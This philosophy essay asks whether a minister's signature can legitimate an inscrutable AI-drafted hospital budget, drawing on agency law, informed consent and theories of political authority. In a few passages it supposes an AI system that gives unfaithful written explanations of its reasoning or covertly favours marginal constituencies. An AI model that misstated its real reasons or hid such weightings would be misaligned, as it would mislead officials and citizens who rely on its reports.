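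A defender of the signature can answer that nobody elects health ministers for their grasp of hospital finance. Perhaps parliament only wanted someone it could question and dismiss, and a signature is enough for that. This is possible, but then it's hard to see why the law gives the minister discretion, since parliament could equally well question and dismiss someone who was required to apply a fixed formula.

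A better reply is that relying on an adviser is itself a judgment. The novelist might let two friends whose taste she trusts cut a hundred books down to ten, and she would still be judging the prize. How far this helps the minister depends on which order she signs. With the effects-only order, she leaves the search for a good distribution to the system but can look at the table, see which towns lose, and refuse, so she keeps a large part of the judgment. With the track-record order, she judges only that the system is reliable. She makes no judgment about this particular order, and would have judged the same whatever budgets the system had produced. If her commission is to set the budgets, calling this "setting them" seems merely to relabel the problem. Citizens might give her a different commission, for instance by voting every few years on the system itself.

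### Delegation, ratification and adoption

An official who signs off on a decision might be doing one of three things, which people who discuss sign-off tend to conflate. She delegates if she gives permission in advance for a decision that someone else will make. She ratifies if she approves something that someone else has already done or decided. She adopts a decision if she makes it herself, on grounds she accepts, and treats what she was given to sign as a proposal.

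A principal has to know more to ratify an agent's act afterward than to authorize it beforehand. Deborah DeMott, the Reporter, or chief drafter, of the *Restatement*, explains in *Ratification* that permission given beforehand can be very general. It may cover everything the agent does on the principal's behalf, and she need not know the terms of any particular deal. When she ratifies, she has to be informed of all the material facts, and it must be clear what she is approving.

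DeMott's example is a Colorado case, *Siener v. Zeff*. A lawyer settled the claim of a client hurt in a car accident for $25,000 without authority, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court held that his actions did not clearly amount to ratification without further investigation of the facts, since nothing he signed indicated that taking the money would ratify the settlement.

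The law requires a person to know more when she approves an act afterwards than when she permits it beforehand. This is probably because a person who delegates knows she is leaving decisions open and chooses someone she trusts to make them. When she ratifies, she can examine a specific act, and she can hardly consent to it without knowing what it is.

Under section 4.06 of the *Restatement*, a ratification does not bind a person who was unaware that she lacked knowledge of material facts, but it does bind her if she knew she lacked that knowledge and ratified anyway. According to the comments on the section, a court may infer that she chose to take the risk of ratifying without full knowledge if she knew of facts that would have led a reasonable person to look further and she did not.

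*Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, shows how far the exception can reach. Shyriaa Henderson had stopped repaying her student loan, and debt collectors kept calling her on a number she had not given in connection with it. United Student Aid Funds owned the loan, but another company had hired the collectors. The fund's audits in 2000, 2009 and 2010 had found collectors calling borrowers on numbers they had not agreed to be called on. The fund recommended corrective action, but it did not object when the same collectors went on working, and it kept taking the payments. The court held that a jury could reasonably find that the fund had ratified the calls, either because it knew about them or through "willful ignorance". One of the three judges dissented. The wording of the law also varies. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*,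 a model jury instruction, requires a conscious decision made with full knowledge of all relevant events.

Courts use these rules mainly to settle who owes what to whom, but the rules also help classify the minister's signature. In form, she adopts a decision, because the system's draft has no legal force until she signs and there is no earlier public act for her to ratify. She also adopts it in substance if she studies the effects-only order, finds her own reasons for it and would have refused it without them. If she only checks the table and lets the order through, she is closer to ratifying something the system has settled. Someone who ratifies a purchase needs to know the goods and the price, but usually not why the agent chose that shop. The minister knows the order's terms, so under the ordinary rule she probably knows enough, unless the system's reasons count as material facts.

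When she signs the track-record order, she knows she is ratifying without the material facts. When she signs the blind order, she is delegating future decisions to a formula, whatever the document is called. That isn't ratification, because the monthly figures don't exist yet.

An official who signs an inscrutable decision usually adopts it in form but ratifies it in substance. Under section 4.06, her ignorance does not release her from what she approved, because she knows that she can't follow the system's reasoning. The same goes for Marjorie Taylor Greene, if she knew she had not read the whole bill when she voted for it. But a minister's ratification might fail if she reads several persuasive pages written by the model and wrongly believes that they give its real reasons. If the real reasons were material, she lacked knowledge of them without being aware of it. An unfaithful explanation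 could therefore undermine her approval more than no explanation would.

The exception is much less convincing when we apply it to citizens. It makes sense to hold a lender who ratifies in ignorance to the result, because the lender is risking its own money and legal position. The minister is risking hospitals that belong to other people. In the chain from voters to machine, she is an agent and the citizens are her principal, so her willingness to take the risk does not show that they accepted it.

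The *Restatement* has a related rule for an agent who wants permission to do something that would otherwise be disloyal, such as dealing with her own company. She must disclose the material facts unless the principal has made it clear that he already knows them or does not wish to know them. Under this rule, only the principal can give up his claim to the facts. If citizens are in a position similar to the principal's, section 4.06 explains why the minister can't disown the order after signing it, but does very little to justify the order to a town that loses its ward.

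### Deciding for people and deciding in their name

Lazar separates three ways in which a community can authorize power. It authorizes public bodies to act *in our name*, using our money, institutions and moral standing, for reasons that apply to us. Private companies in ordinary markets exercise power only *by our leave*, meaning that we tolerate it but they do not represent us. Some private bodies fall in between and act *on our behalf*, doing something we could have given to a public authority. For example, governments have left much of the enforcement of online copyright to the big platforms. The platforms remove more than the law requires to keep their own costs down, and in Lazar's view this amounts to rewriting copyright law without authorization.

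These differences matter because, for Lazar, our claim to know people's reasons is strongest when they act in our name. If a minister adopts certain values in deciding for us, this implies that we endorse them too. The hospital order is plainly an act in our name. The company behind the system may have begun by selling software with our permission, but once its design choices determine which towns keep their wards, its power is hard to describe as ordinary market power.

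Lazar also argues from self-determination. He compares two people who make the same choices. One bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to have a life that goes very well, while the other understands why the choices are right. Lazar thinks the second person is more self-determining, and that a community which relies on opaque processes is likewise less self-determining than it could be. He does not claim that self-determination requires us to understand everything.

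The horoscope is too easy a case, because there is no reason to trust an astrologer. A person who takes a pill on good medical advice, without knowing how it works, still seems to run her own life, but she has usually decided for herself that she wants to get rid of the headache. If the system only found the cheapest way to reach waiting times that the minister had chosen, relying on it would be like taking the pill. But the hospital order also settles which aims count for more, and in that respect the horoscope is a fairer comparison.

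In *Reclaiming the Public*, the legal theorists Dorfman and Harel make a stronger claim about acting in people's name. The first chapter, *A Public Conception of Political Authority*, contrasts this with deciding *for* people. A lifeguard who tells you not to dive into a shallow pool decides for you, in your interest, but nobody would call the decision yours. Political authority is different, they argue, because citizens must be able to regard its decisions as their own, and for this the decisions must reflect the citizens' perspective. They consider this necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. The authority must also be minimally just, for instance, and its subjects' values must not be radically at odds with one another.

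Dorfman and Harel illustrate the difference with a passage in Exodus in which the Israelites promise to do all that God has said. On the traditional reading, they promised this before they knew the rules. Dorfman and Harel allow that the rules may be just, that the people consented, and that everyone may have had an equal say in the decision to submit. They still call the system tyrannical, because it makes rules for the Israelites but not in their name.

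Hobbes's reading of Moses supports the contrast between governing in one's own name and governing in another's. He treats Moses as God's representative, who governed the Israelites in God's name. A minister who can defend the closure of a ward only by pointing to the system's output is in a similar position, since she is passing on a decision made elsewhere to the people it affects. One could also explain the problem more simply, by saying that people who don't know the rules haven't properly consented to them.

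Dorfman and Harel describe two ways, which they regard as equally plausible, for an official to reflect the citizens' perspective. She may follow citizens' judgments and preferences, or she may decide in line with features that make them who they are, such as their culture or where they live. She does not have to do whatever citizens say they want, but either way she has to defer to something about them, and she needs a method for finding out what it is.

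So far nothing rules out a machine. A system trained on large surveys of how citizens weigh travel against waiting might reflect their views better than a minister who rarely leaves the capital. Dorfman and Harel even leave open whether a representative must want to adopt the citizens' perspective or only has to act accordingly. But in a chapter called "Why Not Artificial Intelligence?", they add that a decision in our name needs public discussion and open debate, so it has to be transparent and citizens must be able to take part in it and challenge it. AI algorithms often fail these conditions, they argue, for structural reasons that better engineering would not remove, and they conclude that using AI for certain public decisions is impermissible. This argument counts heavily against letting the system set budgets alone, but less clearly against a minister who publishes the system's draft,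 hears the towns and changes the order where they persuade her.

One of their own examples may be a better argument against signing what one doesn't understand. Daniel supports the death penalty only because he mistakenly believes that it deters crime. Alan, his representative, might represent him best by voting against it, even though Daniel says he wants it. Alan can claim this only because he knows why Daniel holds his view and can connect his vote to that reason. If Alan had voted the same way but couldn't say why, Daniel couldn't tell whether Alan had understood him or ignored him.

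Suppose most citizens want to keep small maternity wards open, and the order closes several. The citizens may want the wards only because they think small wards save lives, when closing them would save more. Or the system may have given their wishes no weight. The table of effects would look the same in both cases. If the minister herself can show, with evidence about births and distances, that the closures serve the citizens' aim of saving lives, she can claim to have decided in their name even though nobody can follow the system's reasoning. Otherwise, she may still have made a good decision for them, as the lifeguard does.

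## Whether authorization must be informed, as consent must be

A patient who agrees to an operation makes it permissible for a surgeon to cut him open. If he thought he was agreeing to a new bandage, he has not permitted the operation, whatever he signed. One argument against the minister's signature applies the same idea to public decisions:

1. Authorization works like consent, in that it makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong people.
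2. Consent does not do this if the person who gives it is ignorant of what she is consenting to.
3. An official who signs an inscrutable decision is ignorant of what she is authorizing.
4. So her signature does not make the decision permissible, and the decision is not legitimate.

The conclusion follows only if the official's ignorance is the kind that invalidates consent. The patient who expects a bandage doesn't know what the surgeon will do to him. A minister with the effects-only order knows what will happen to every hospital, but not the system's reasons for it.

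### Arguments from consent and from autonomy

Lazar makes a more cautious version of this argument. He describes authorization as structurally similar to consent, though more institutional and always collective. He infers that uninformed authorization is of doubtful effect because uninformed consent is. He thinks authorizing someone to exercise power in secret is relevantly like consenting to an act without knowing what it is. In this version, the citizens have to be informed, and they authorize the minister. Lazar also thinks legitimacy and authority come in degrees, so opacity could weaken them without destroying them.

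His example of the person who lives by a horoscope supports this cautious conclusion better than it supports the numbered argument. Suppose the astrologer tells her to have her gallbladder removed in March. If she understands the procedure, its risks and the alternatives, her consent is valid, however silly her reason for agreeing. She may be less self-determining than someone who understands why the operation is a good idea, but the surgeon may still operate. A community that follows an opaque system could be in the same position.

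Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, reaches a stronger conclusion by a different route. He begins with Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected legislatures with single-issue ones, each with about 300 members chosen by lot. Guerrero expects these bodies to respond better to public opinion and to govern better. Slater points out that if only responsiveness and good government matter, an AI system might do better still. He imagines one called Landru, which tracks what everyone wants and drafts better policies than politicians do. Politicians start adopting its drafts unchanged, and eventually a referendum hands all policy over to it. Slater thinks Landru's laws still lack authorization, even though he stipulates that they are good laws that a fully informed public would favour.

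He illustrates this with an employer and an assistant. If the assistant orders new furniture without asking, the employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she was about to request it. If she has told the assistant to make a wide range of decisions alone, including important ones, ordering the furniture no longer wrongs her. But she may feel that something is missing, because she didn't make the decision herself.

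Slater explains what is missing by extending the philosopher Ben Colburn's account of personal autonomy to whole communities. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomy is valuable, and a community has it only if it is the author of its own collective life.
2. To be the author, it must be responsible for its important decisions. They must be recognizably its own choices, and it must be liable for their consequences.
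3. A public that knows nothing about a policy or the reasons in its favour isn't responsible in this way, so it must be sufficiently informed when it authorizes the policy.
4. If the AI behind a law is a black box, so that people can see what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between, the public cannot be informed.
5. So the public cannot authorize the law.

The weak step is from the third claim to the fourth. Slater asks for reasons for a policy, but his remedy is AI that can explain how it reached its conclusion, which is different. As with the little-used ward, economists may be able to defend a closure without knowing how the system arrived at it. Slater might answer that an argument found afterwards isn't why the policy was chosen, but it is the minister's reason for choosing the policy if she would have refused to sign without it. Slater's argument therefore rules out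 only those black-box laws that nobody can defend independently.

The example of the employer and the assistant also shows more about autonomy than about legitimacy. Once the employer has given general permission, the assistant's furniture orders are permissible. The employer is less involved in her own affairs, which may be a real loss, but this gives her no ground for sending the furniture back. Landru could likewise reduce a community's autonomy without making illegitimate laws, provided that the community's permission was valid. Slater himself counts voting for representatives as a form of authorization, and he allows that in some contexts the public need only indicate a general direction.

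### How far authorization resembles consent

Consent protects people partly through refusal, and a refusal doesn't have to be informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a patient who turns down a safe and useful operation because of a simple misunderstanding that there is no time to correct. His decision isn't autonomous, but medical practice still forbids doctors to strap him down and operate. So when a doctor lacks informed consent, the default is usually to leave the patient alone.

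The minister has no such default. If she refuses to sign the order because she doesn't understand it, the hospitals still need money on the first of the month. Keeping last year's budgets also imposes a decision on them, and she may not understand those budgets either. A town can't veto a budget the way a patient can refuse treatment, because a budget that needed the consent of every town that lost money would hardly ever pass.

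Consent also requires a reasonable alternative. Lazar makes this point about digital platforms, whose terms people accept because staying offline would be too great a burden. People can't easily opt out of being governed either. If authorization had to meet every condition on consent, it would fail for the open order as well. Authorization must get some of its force elsewhere, perhaps from citizens' equal say in giving it.

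So the first premise of the consent argument is too strong if it means that authorization is simply consent by a large group. But it may still be right that ignorance undermines authorization, because there is little point in asking people for permission, individually or as a group, if they can't tell what they are permitting.

### What a patient has to understand

Medicine is a good test of the premise about ignorant consent, because the Stanford entry treats informed consent as a legitimacy requirement in much the same sense. Without informed consent, a substantial intervention in a competent adult's body is normally impermissible, even if her doctors recommend it.

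In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Faden and Beauchamp give an influential account of informed consent as autonomous authorization. The patient must give this authorization intentionally, with understanding, and without being controlled by anyone else. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, attribute to them a version of the view that the patient must understand everything he would consider relevant to his decision. This would normally include a serious side effect.

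People often fall short of this. Millum and Bromwich cite a study of American cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment being tested had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Some 64% failed to recognize that joining a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. The philosopher Tom Dougherty observes that malpractice is widespread if patients must understand what doctors disclose to them. And if no feasible reform would secure understanding, insisting on it would rule out valuable treatment and research. Medical ethics therefore has its own parity problem, since much ordinary practice may also fail a standard strict enough for the minister to fail it.

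Millum and Bromwich respond by requiring less understanding. On their account, a person who consents must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. Because consent changes the rights and duties between two people, they take the last requirement to mean understanding that change. If a patient agrees to let a nurse draw his blood, he must understand that she may now put a needle in his arm and take a small amount. He needn't know the risks. But his permission covers only what they have both understood, so the nurse may not take two pints on the grounds that he agreed to a blood draw.

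Millum and Bromwich (2018) add in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that one could describe the same blood draw at the level of molecules, in terms that neither the patient nor the doctor might understand. That ignorance doesn't matter, because the molecular details don't affect who may do what to whom.

Even people who want a much stricter rule for informed consent don't require patients to understand how a treatment works at the molecular level. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that the law should put less weight on technical disclosure and require doctors to make sure patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. An encyclopedia entry, *Informed Consent*, limits the risks patients must understand to those a reasonable patient needs to know to decide among the alternatives.

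Suppose a doctor offers a patient with epilepsy a tablet that halved seizures in a large trial, although nobody knows how it works. She tells him about the side effects and the other drugs he could take, and he agrees. His consent can be valid on any of these accounts. The mechanism can matter if a patient cares about it, as a Jehovah's Witness cares whether a treatment involves blood, but most people with epilepsy would only want to know whether the tablet works and what it might do to them.

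If a patient can consent to taking a tablet without knowing how it works, perhaps a minister can authorize a budget without knowing how a system produced it. This weakens the claim that an official who signs an inscrutable decision lacks the knowledge that authorization requires.

Lazar replies that the tablet is a special case. It has been tested in trials, and the patient also has good reason to trust his doctor, since both want him to get better. But the town that loses its ward and the district that gains the money want different things, and the supplier may mainly want to renew its contract.

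A further difference, which seems more important, is that a tablet has no reasons for helping one patient and not another, while a system trained on past budgets might have learned from them to favour marginal constituencies. This would be less like an unknown chemical pathway than like a doctor who prescribes the tablet because its maker pays her. The Declaration of Helsinki, a code of research ethics that Millum and Bromwich quote, requires researchers to tell volunteers about funding sources and possible conflicts of interest. So the medical comparison gives more support for authorizing a system without understanding its computation than for authorizing it without knowing what it favours.

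### Reasons nobody knows and reasons somebody hides

Millum and Bromwich distinguish what a person must understand to give valid consent from what others must tell them. They imagine a researcher testing a drug whose risks include A, B and C. In one case she knows only about A and B, through no fault of her own. She tells a volunteer about them and adds that there may be unknown risks. In the other case she also knows about C but doesn't mention it. The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, yet his consent seems valid when nobody knew about C and invalid when the researcher hid it. They argue that by hiding C she illegitimately controls his decision, even if she only wanted to spare him worry.

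If they are right, secrecy and inscrutability affect authorization differently. Suppose the supplier knows that the hospital system gives weight to local house prices and keeps this a trade secret. The minister's approval is defective in the same way as the volunteer's. If instead nobody can find out what the system gives weight to, and the supplier tells her so, she may know no more than in the first case, but nobody is controlling her decision by withholding information. Lazar's comparison with power exercised in secret is therefore easier to defend than its extension to systems that nobody understands.

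Some facts about an inscrutable system are known but hidden. Its designers know what they told it to aim at, what data they used, and often which value judgments they made. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud 2025), a study of AI tools for summarizing public opinion, calls for such design choices to be made explicit so that people can assess their legitimacy and, where relevant, consent to them. That demand is just as reasonable for hospital budgets. A supplier would also be hiding something if it presented the model's written reasoning as the real basis of the order while knowing that such reasoning is often unfaithful.

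How much an official should disclose depends partly on what people expect to hear. Millum and Bromwich note that you can lend someone your car for an hour without knowing why he wants it, since borrowers don't normally have to say. But people normally expect a government that closes a ward to say why. If the minister keeps her reasons to herself, she is hiding something the town can fairly expect to hear, and if she has none, she should at least admit it.

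### Blanket consent, waivers and proxies

Some consent forms contain almost no information. Temple Health describes "blanket" forms, which consist of general statements that the patient has heard and understood all the potential risks and alternatives. A preamble stating that the minister "has considered all relevant matters" can be just as uninformative.

In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their medical ethics textbook, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress discuss a competent person who signs a consent form without reading or understanding it. Depending on the context, they say, he may be trusting his doctor. He then autonomously authorizes *the doctor* to proceed, but not *the procedure*, because he lacks material information about it. They see no general conflict between autonomy and deference. A Catholic who decides against an abortion because she accepts the church's authority can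 be acting autonomously, and so can a patient who chooses to follow medical advice.

This distinction fits the track-record order well. On Beauchamp and Childress's account, the minister authorizes the use of the system but not this particular set of budgets. Whether that is enough depends on what her commission covers.

A patient may also decline information from his doctor. He might not want to hear the risks of an operation, for example, because they would only frighten him. Most people would respect this, since the information is for his benefit and the risk is to his body. The minister can't decline information about the hospitals on the same ground, because she would be giving up a protection that exists for the towns. Similarly, an agent can't waive disclosure on her principal's behalf without authority.

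The minister is more like a proxy. When patients can't decide for themselves, the Stanford entry notes, the power to consent may pass to someone else or to instructions they wrote earlier. Suppose a daughter has to decide about her unconscious father's heart operation, and she tells the surgeon that she doesn't want to hear the risks. Her signature is much harder to accept than her father's would be if he had said the same about his own operation. The comparison is imperfect because citizens are awake and can speak for themselves, and because the minister acts for millions of people whose interests conflict. But these differences seem to give her more reason to find out what the order does, and she can also ask the people she acts for.

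A proxy still doesn't need to know everything a good decision-maker would want to know. Millum and Bromwich describe Billy, who is about to join a trial of a stimulation device implanted in the brain. He stares out of the window while the doctor talks, barely skims the form and asks no questions. His consent might be valid, because he realizes that surgeons will open his skull and implant something. But Millum and Bromwich agree that it seems wrong to enrol him. They explain this by a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. On that model, a minister who signs the effects-only order without asking any questions about it could have the right to sign and still be failing in her duty.

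### Signing without reading

Contract law requires much less understanding. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner bought a cigarette machine by signing an order form whose small print excluded any warranty not stated in it. She sued when the machine did not work properly. The court held that her signature bound her whether or not she had read the form, provided there was no fraud or misrepresentation.

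A defender of the minister's signature could appeal to this rule, since nobody forced her to sign and she knew that the document was an order with legal force. If anyone could undo a public order by proving that the official had only skimmed it, hospitals could not safely rely on their budgets to hire nurses.

That is a good reason for courts to treat the order as valid, but it does little to make the order legitimate. The rule protects the other party, who can see the signature but not what was in the signer's head. It applies whether or not the café owner approved the exclusion in any meaningful sense. She was also risking only her own money, like the lender that ratifies in ignorance. Lazar raises a similar objection to consent on digital platforms, where the data one person shares can reveal things about others. He argues that we have no authority to impose the burdens of our consent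 on other people.

Imposing burdens on other people is a large part of a minister's job, as every budget shows. The difference between her and the café owner therefore shows only that her signature can't supply the permission by itself, as the café owner's did, not that she may never bind others to something she hasn't read. She has to get her power to bind the towns from the citizens, with any conditions they attached. One could argue that these conditions should include knowing what she is signing, for the same reason one would expect it of the daughter in the hospital.

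### Whose understanding counts

In the numbered argument the official gives the authorization, so it is her ignorance that matters. In the versions that Lazar and Slater defend, the public gives it. Either can be informed when the other is not. A minister might understand every figure in an order that voters have never heard of, or a journalist might explain the order to the whole country although the minister never read it.

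If every citizen had to understand every decision, no government would be legitimate. Slater avoids this by requiring that the explanation suit at least some human beings, who can then explain it to others. The Stanford entry describes a similar argument about medicine, in which a doctor gives a patient a simple explanation that she could follow if she tried, but she doesn't try. On this view, many areas of life require only that a person had the opportunity to choose well, not that she did.

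Slater's answer is sensible, but it is in some tension with the rest of his argument. He objects to rule by lot because a small group decides for everyone, and he insists that the whole public must have a say, yet he allows a small group to do most of the understanding. A citizen who votes for a policy because a well-informed neighbour explained it to her may roughly understand the reasons, or may have little more than the neighbour's word that it is sound. If the neighbour's word is enough, it is not obvious why she couldn't accept an auditor's word that the system performs well. Slater could then no longer reject the black box, since auditors can test a system whose reasoning nobody understands.

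The best reply is probably that an explanation of the reasons, unlike an auditor's assurance, lets her object to them. If she hears that the ward will close because the formula puts shorter waiting lists above shorter journeys, she can say, without understanding the statistics, that this is the wrong priority for a region with bad roads. If she hears only that the auditors are satisfied, she can ask who they are, but not much else. Slater's explainers are therefore useful only if they pass on the trade-offs. They are also safer if some of them don't work for the ministry, since a citizen who can't follow the original needs another way to catch a misleading summary.

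Representatives can do some of the understanding on citizens' behalf. Lazar accepts that some explanations should go to them rather than directly to the public. For example, a country's armed forces shouldn't publish how an AI system helped to choose a target, but they should explain it in a secure setting to the people entrusted with overseeing them. The official's understanding then matters because citizens depend on it. Hospital budgets aren't military secrets, so this doesn't justify withholding an explanation from the town, but it does explain why a well-informed minister matters even to voters who will never read the order. If she and her staff can't say which trade-offs the order makes, probably few people outside the ministry can.

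### The four hospital orders

The open order meets all these standards, provided that the minister is willing to explain it.

The effects-only order meets Millum and Bromwich's minimal standard, since the minister knows what will happen to each hospital. It falls short of the stricter medical standards because a patient should also hear about the alternatives, and her table contains none. The system's inscrutability does not cause this gap, since her staff could run two or three other formulas and show her which towns would lose under each. They could also change the inputs to see whether something objectionable, such as how a town voted, affects its budget, and get the supplier to disclose its engineers' choices. If the minister then decides that the order is the best available option and tells the public that nobody knows how the system found it, the consent argument gives little reason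 to call it illegitimate. The argument has some force if she signs the table as it stands, but only because she did not learn things she could have.

With the track-record order, she authorizes the system, not the budgets. Her approval might still cover a routine order, because she and the hospitals share a rough idea of what a routine year looks like. But if the system closed no wards in the five years the auditors checked, closing several would be like the second pint of blood, and her approval much less plausibly covers it.

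The argument applies most directly to the blind order. The minister knows that the hospitals will receive whatever the formula yields, and a very permissive reading of the minimal standard might accept this as knowing what she is approving. But a consent form that let a surgeon do whatever a machine might recommend over the coming year would be a poor one. The order would be easier to defend if it set limits, for instance that no hospital may lose more than 3% of its budget and that no ward may close without a separate decision. The minister still couldn't predict the figures, but she could tell a town the worst that might happen to it and decide whether that was acceptable. Such an order would be partly an effects-only order, and nobody would have to understand the formula to write the limits.

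## Legitimacy from procedure: whether the reasons must be open to the public

Suppose the minister has compared the alternatives, capped what any hospital can lose and found her own reasons for the order, so a town has little to complain about under the argument from consent. She then signs the order but keeps her reasons secret. On many versions of the procedural view, the order is still not fully legitimate, because people who live under a public decision must be able to examine the reasons for it. If so, the legitimacy of an inscrutable order depends partly on whether the public must see the system's reasons or the minister's.

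### Why knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund asked what is wrong with epistocracy, or rule by the people who know best. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), sets out the argument for epistocracy that Estlund wanted to answer:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and we should judge the legitimacy of procedures by these outcomes.
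2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes these are.
3. If there are such people, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the power to decide.
4. So a society's procedures are more likely to be legitimate if a knowledgeable elite decides.

Anyone who judges governments by their results will find this argument hard to resist. Estlund can grant that some people know better, because he objects to the third step. In his view, coercion is legitimate only if one can justify it to every qualified point of view. "Qualified" excludes unreasonable views, such as the view that only one's own region matters, but not the views of people who merely know less. A professor of health economics may understand hospitals better than a small-town mayor, but the mayor can reasonably refuse to accept that the professor should therefore rule him.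 Danaher notes that Estlund also appeals to reasonable suspicion of the elite, but sets that argument aside.

That suspicion seems just as reasonable when the supposed expert is an AI system. A mayor might suspect the system of favouring cities. He may be wrong, but on Estlund's view it's enough that a reasonable person could doubt the system's expertise.

But the minister can answer that she has the right to decide because she won an election, not because the system knows best. The mayor can accept that claim while distrusting her software. Estlund's argument therefore applies to her only if signing amounts to letting the system rule. Signing may well amount to that in the track-record order, where she would have signed whatever the system produced.

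Getting from "justifiable to everyone" to "open to everyone" also takes a further step. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, reconstructs this step for theories that resemble Estlund's, though he doesn't hold them himself. Suppose the order is justifiable to you by reasons that everyone openly shares. You can then see that it is justifiable to everyone else too. If there is also a justification you can accept for the principle that whatever is justifiable to everyone is legitimate, you can work out that the order is legitimate. But if people don't openly share the reasons, an order might be acceptable to everyone without anyone being in a position to know it.

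### Danaher's argument about algorithms

Estlund had in mind a stable group of people who are generally wiser than the rest. Danaher, following Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, thinks this is too narrow, since a group may know better only for a while, only about one subject, or only when its members put their knowledge together. What matters is that we hand someone power because they know better, and we can do the same with an algorithm. He reads Estlund's conditions as requiring that people be able to understand the reasons behind a procedure, and argues as follows:

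1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
3. So reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of decision-making procedures.

Danaher concludes only that opacity threatens legitimacy, because he thinks legitimacy depends on outcomes as well as procedures. He argues that counting only outcomes could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever this led to more accurate verdicts, while counting only procedures could justify a respectful process that clearly led to a bad decision. Opacity is therefore a loss to weigh against the benefits of algorithms, which he takes seriously. An algorithm might catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and might even treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, although its designers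 can build their own biases into it.

Danaher illustrates the loss with Amazon's warehouses. Warehouses have usually kept similar items together, so anyone could learn where the books were. Amazon introduced an algorithm that puts each item wherever there is free space, and workers then needed a route from the algorithm to find anything. They understood that this saved space and time, but they could no longer find their own way around. Danaher fears that the gradual adoption of convenient systems could leave people similarly unable to navigate public decision-making.

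Danaher's argument that citizens need more than a system's general rationale is a reply to the obvious objection that the workers knew enough. If a tax agency uses a complicated system, for example, it is not enough for citizens to know that it picks out the people most likely to be evading tax. To respect citizens as moral equals, he argues, the state must let them "scrutinise and critically engage with the factors" that make the system work, though not in extremely fine detail.

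He asserts this more than he argues for it, but one can defend it. A general rationale is the same whatever the system decides, so a town told only that the formula serves patients learns nothing it could dispute.

The requirement of participation raises a different problem. The minister can hold hearings on a draft she doesn't understand as easily as on any other. But if a town persuades her to restore its ward, she has to find the money elsewhere in the draft, and she may not know which of the other seventy-nine figures she can safely change. That gives her a reason to leave the draft as it is, which makes the hearings less useful.

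### Whether human review solves the problem

The minister's signature is a kind of human review, which European law already relied on when Danaher wrote. The 1995 Data Protection Directive, since replaced, gave people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions "based solely on automated processing", with some exceptions.

Danaher has two doubts about this solution. The first is that review may be impossible if nobody can interpret the system, or if it makes sense only in combination with many other algorithms. Governments could insist on interpretable systems, but these may perform worse, and companies and agencies with an interest in the existing systems will resist. Such a rule is also hard to impose once people depend on an opaque system.

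The second doubt applies even when a system is interpretable. Ordinary citizens can't review it themselves, so they have to rely on specialists, and so do judges who hear appeals. Danaher thinks that neither would have the confidence to challenge the specialists' account. Human review would then replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts, which Estlund originally objected to.

One could reply that governments have always depended on experts. Danaher answers that this is a compromise we should escape if we can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. That's a fair worry, but epistocracy means rule by experts, and a minister who hears two statisticians disagree and then rejects the draft has used expert advice without handing over her power. The second doubt therefore seems too pessimistic about ministers who are able and willing to say no. The first is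 more serious, because advisers can't explain reasoning to her that no human can follow.

Danaher also considers giving citizens their own AI assistants. He objects that citizens would have to trust whoever built the assistants, and that working with a computer can encourage deference. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen's observation that, when teams of people and computers played the best chess, top-ranked players could be worse partners than weaker ones because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer. Chess has an agreed measure of success, so one can show that a player's interference was a mistake. Hospital funding has no such measure, so it would be harder to show that a minister who took her review seriously had made the budget worse.

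A mayor can now ask a chatbot to explain a funding formula, so the assistants are no longer far-fetched. The chatbot may help a good deal if the formula is merely complex. If the formula is inscrutable, the chatbot can suggest reasons for the closure but can't tell him the system's actual reasons.

### The publicity requirement and the litter constables

Under Lazar's publicity requirement, citizens must be able to check both how officials use their power and who authorized them to use it. He imagines a state that always uses its power for good ends, but whose citizens can never find out whether it keeps to its limits or who gave it the right to act. He thinks it is almost true by definition that such a state lacks legitimacy and authority.

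Lazar's argument is partly practical, since citizens can't hold officials to rules if they can't tell whether the officials are keeping them. It is also about equality. He holds that social relations consist partly in how people understand them, and infers that if you can't tell whether those in power are treating you as an equal, then they aren't. If an employer pays all his staff fairly but keeps their pay secret, they have to take his word that it is fair, and this dependence is an inequality even if he never abuses it. Thomas Christiano, whom Brinkmann quotes, similarly requires that just institutions be able to "display the fact of their justice to ordinary persons".

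For authority, Lazar gives the example of a town that appoints a thousand special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and tells each one privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. If she had real authority, her order would give you at least some reason to obey. But she can't show that she has it, and you can't check. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give her authority because it appointed her in secret.

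The example is persuasive, but it shows only that authority needs public credentials. If the town gave each constable a numbered badge and published the list, the problem would disappear, even though nobody could say why the computer had chosen a particular constable and not her neighbour. The minister's signature serves the same purpose as the badge, because it shows the towns that the order comes from the person legally entitled to make it. So even the blind order could pass the test that the secret constables fail.

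A constable's badge would not be enough, however, if she could fine anyone she liked without saying what they had dropped. People would know that she had the right to issue fines, but not whether she was using it within its limits. A minister's limits come partly from the statute. Parliament funds hospitals for certain purposes, and a table of gains and losses doesn't show whether a cut serves them. Suppose the system reduced one hospital's budget because similar hospitals had wasted money. The director could fairly object that her hospital had not wasted any, but only if she were told the reason for the cut.

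### Who should get an explanation, and of what

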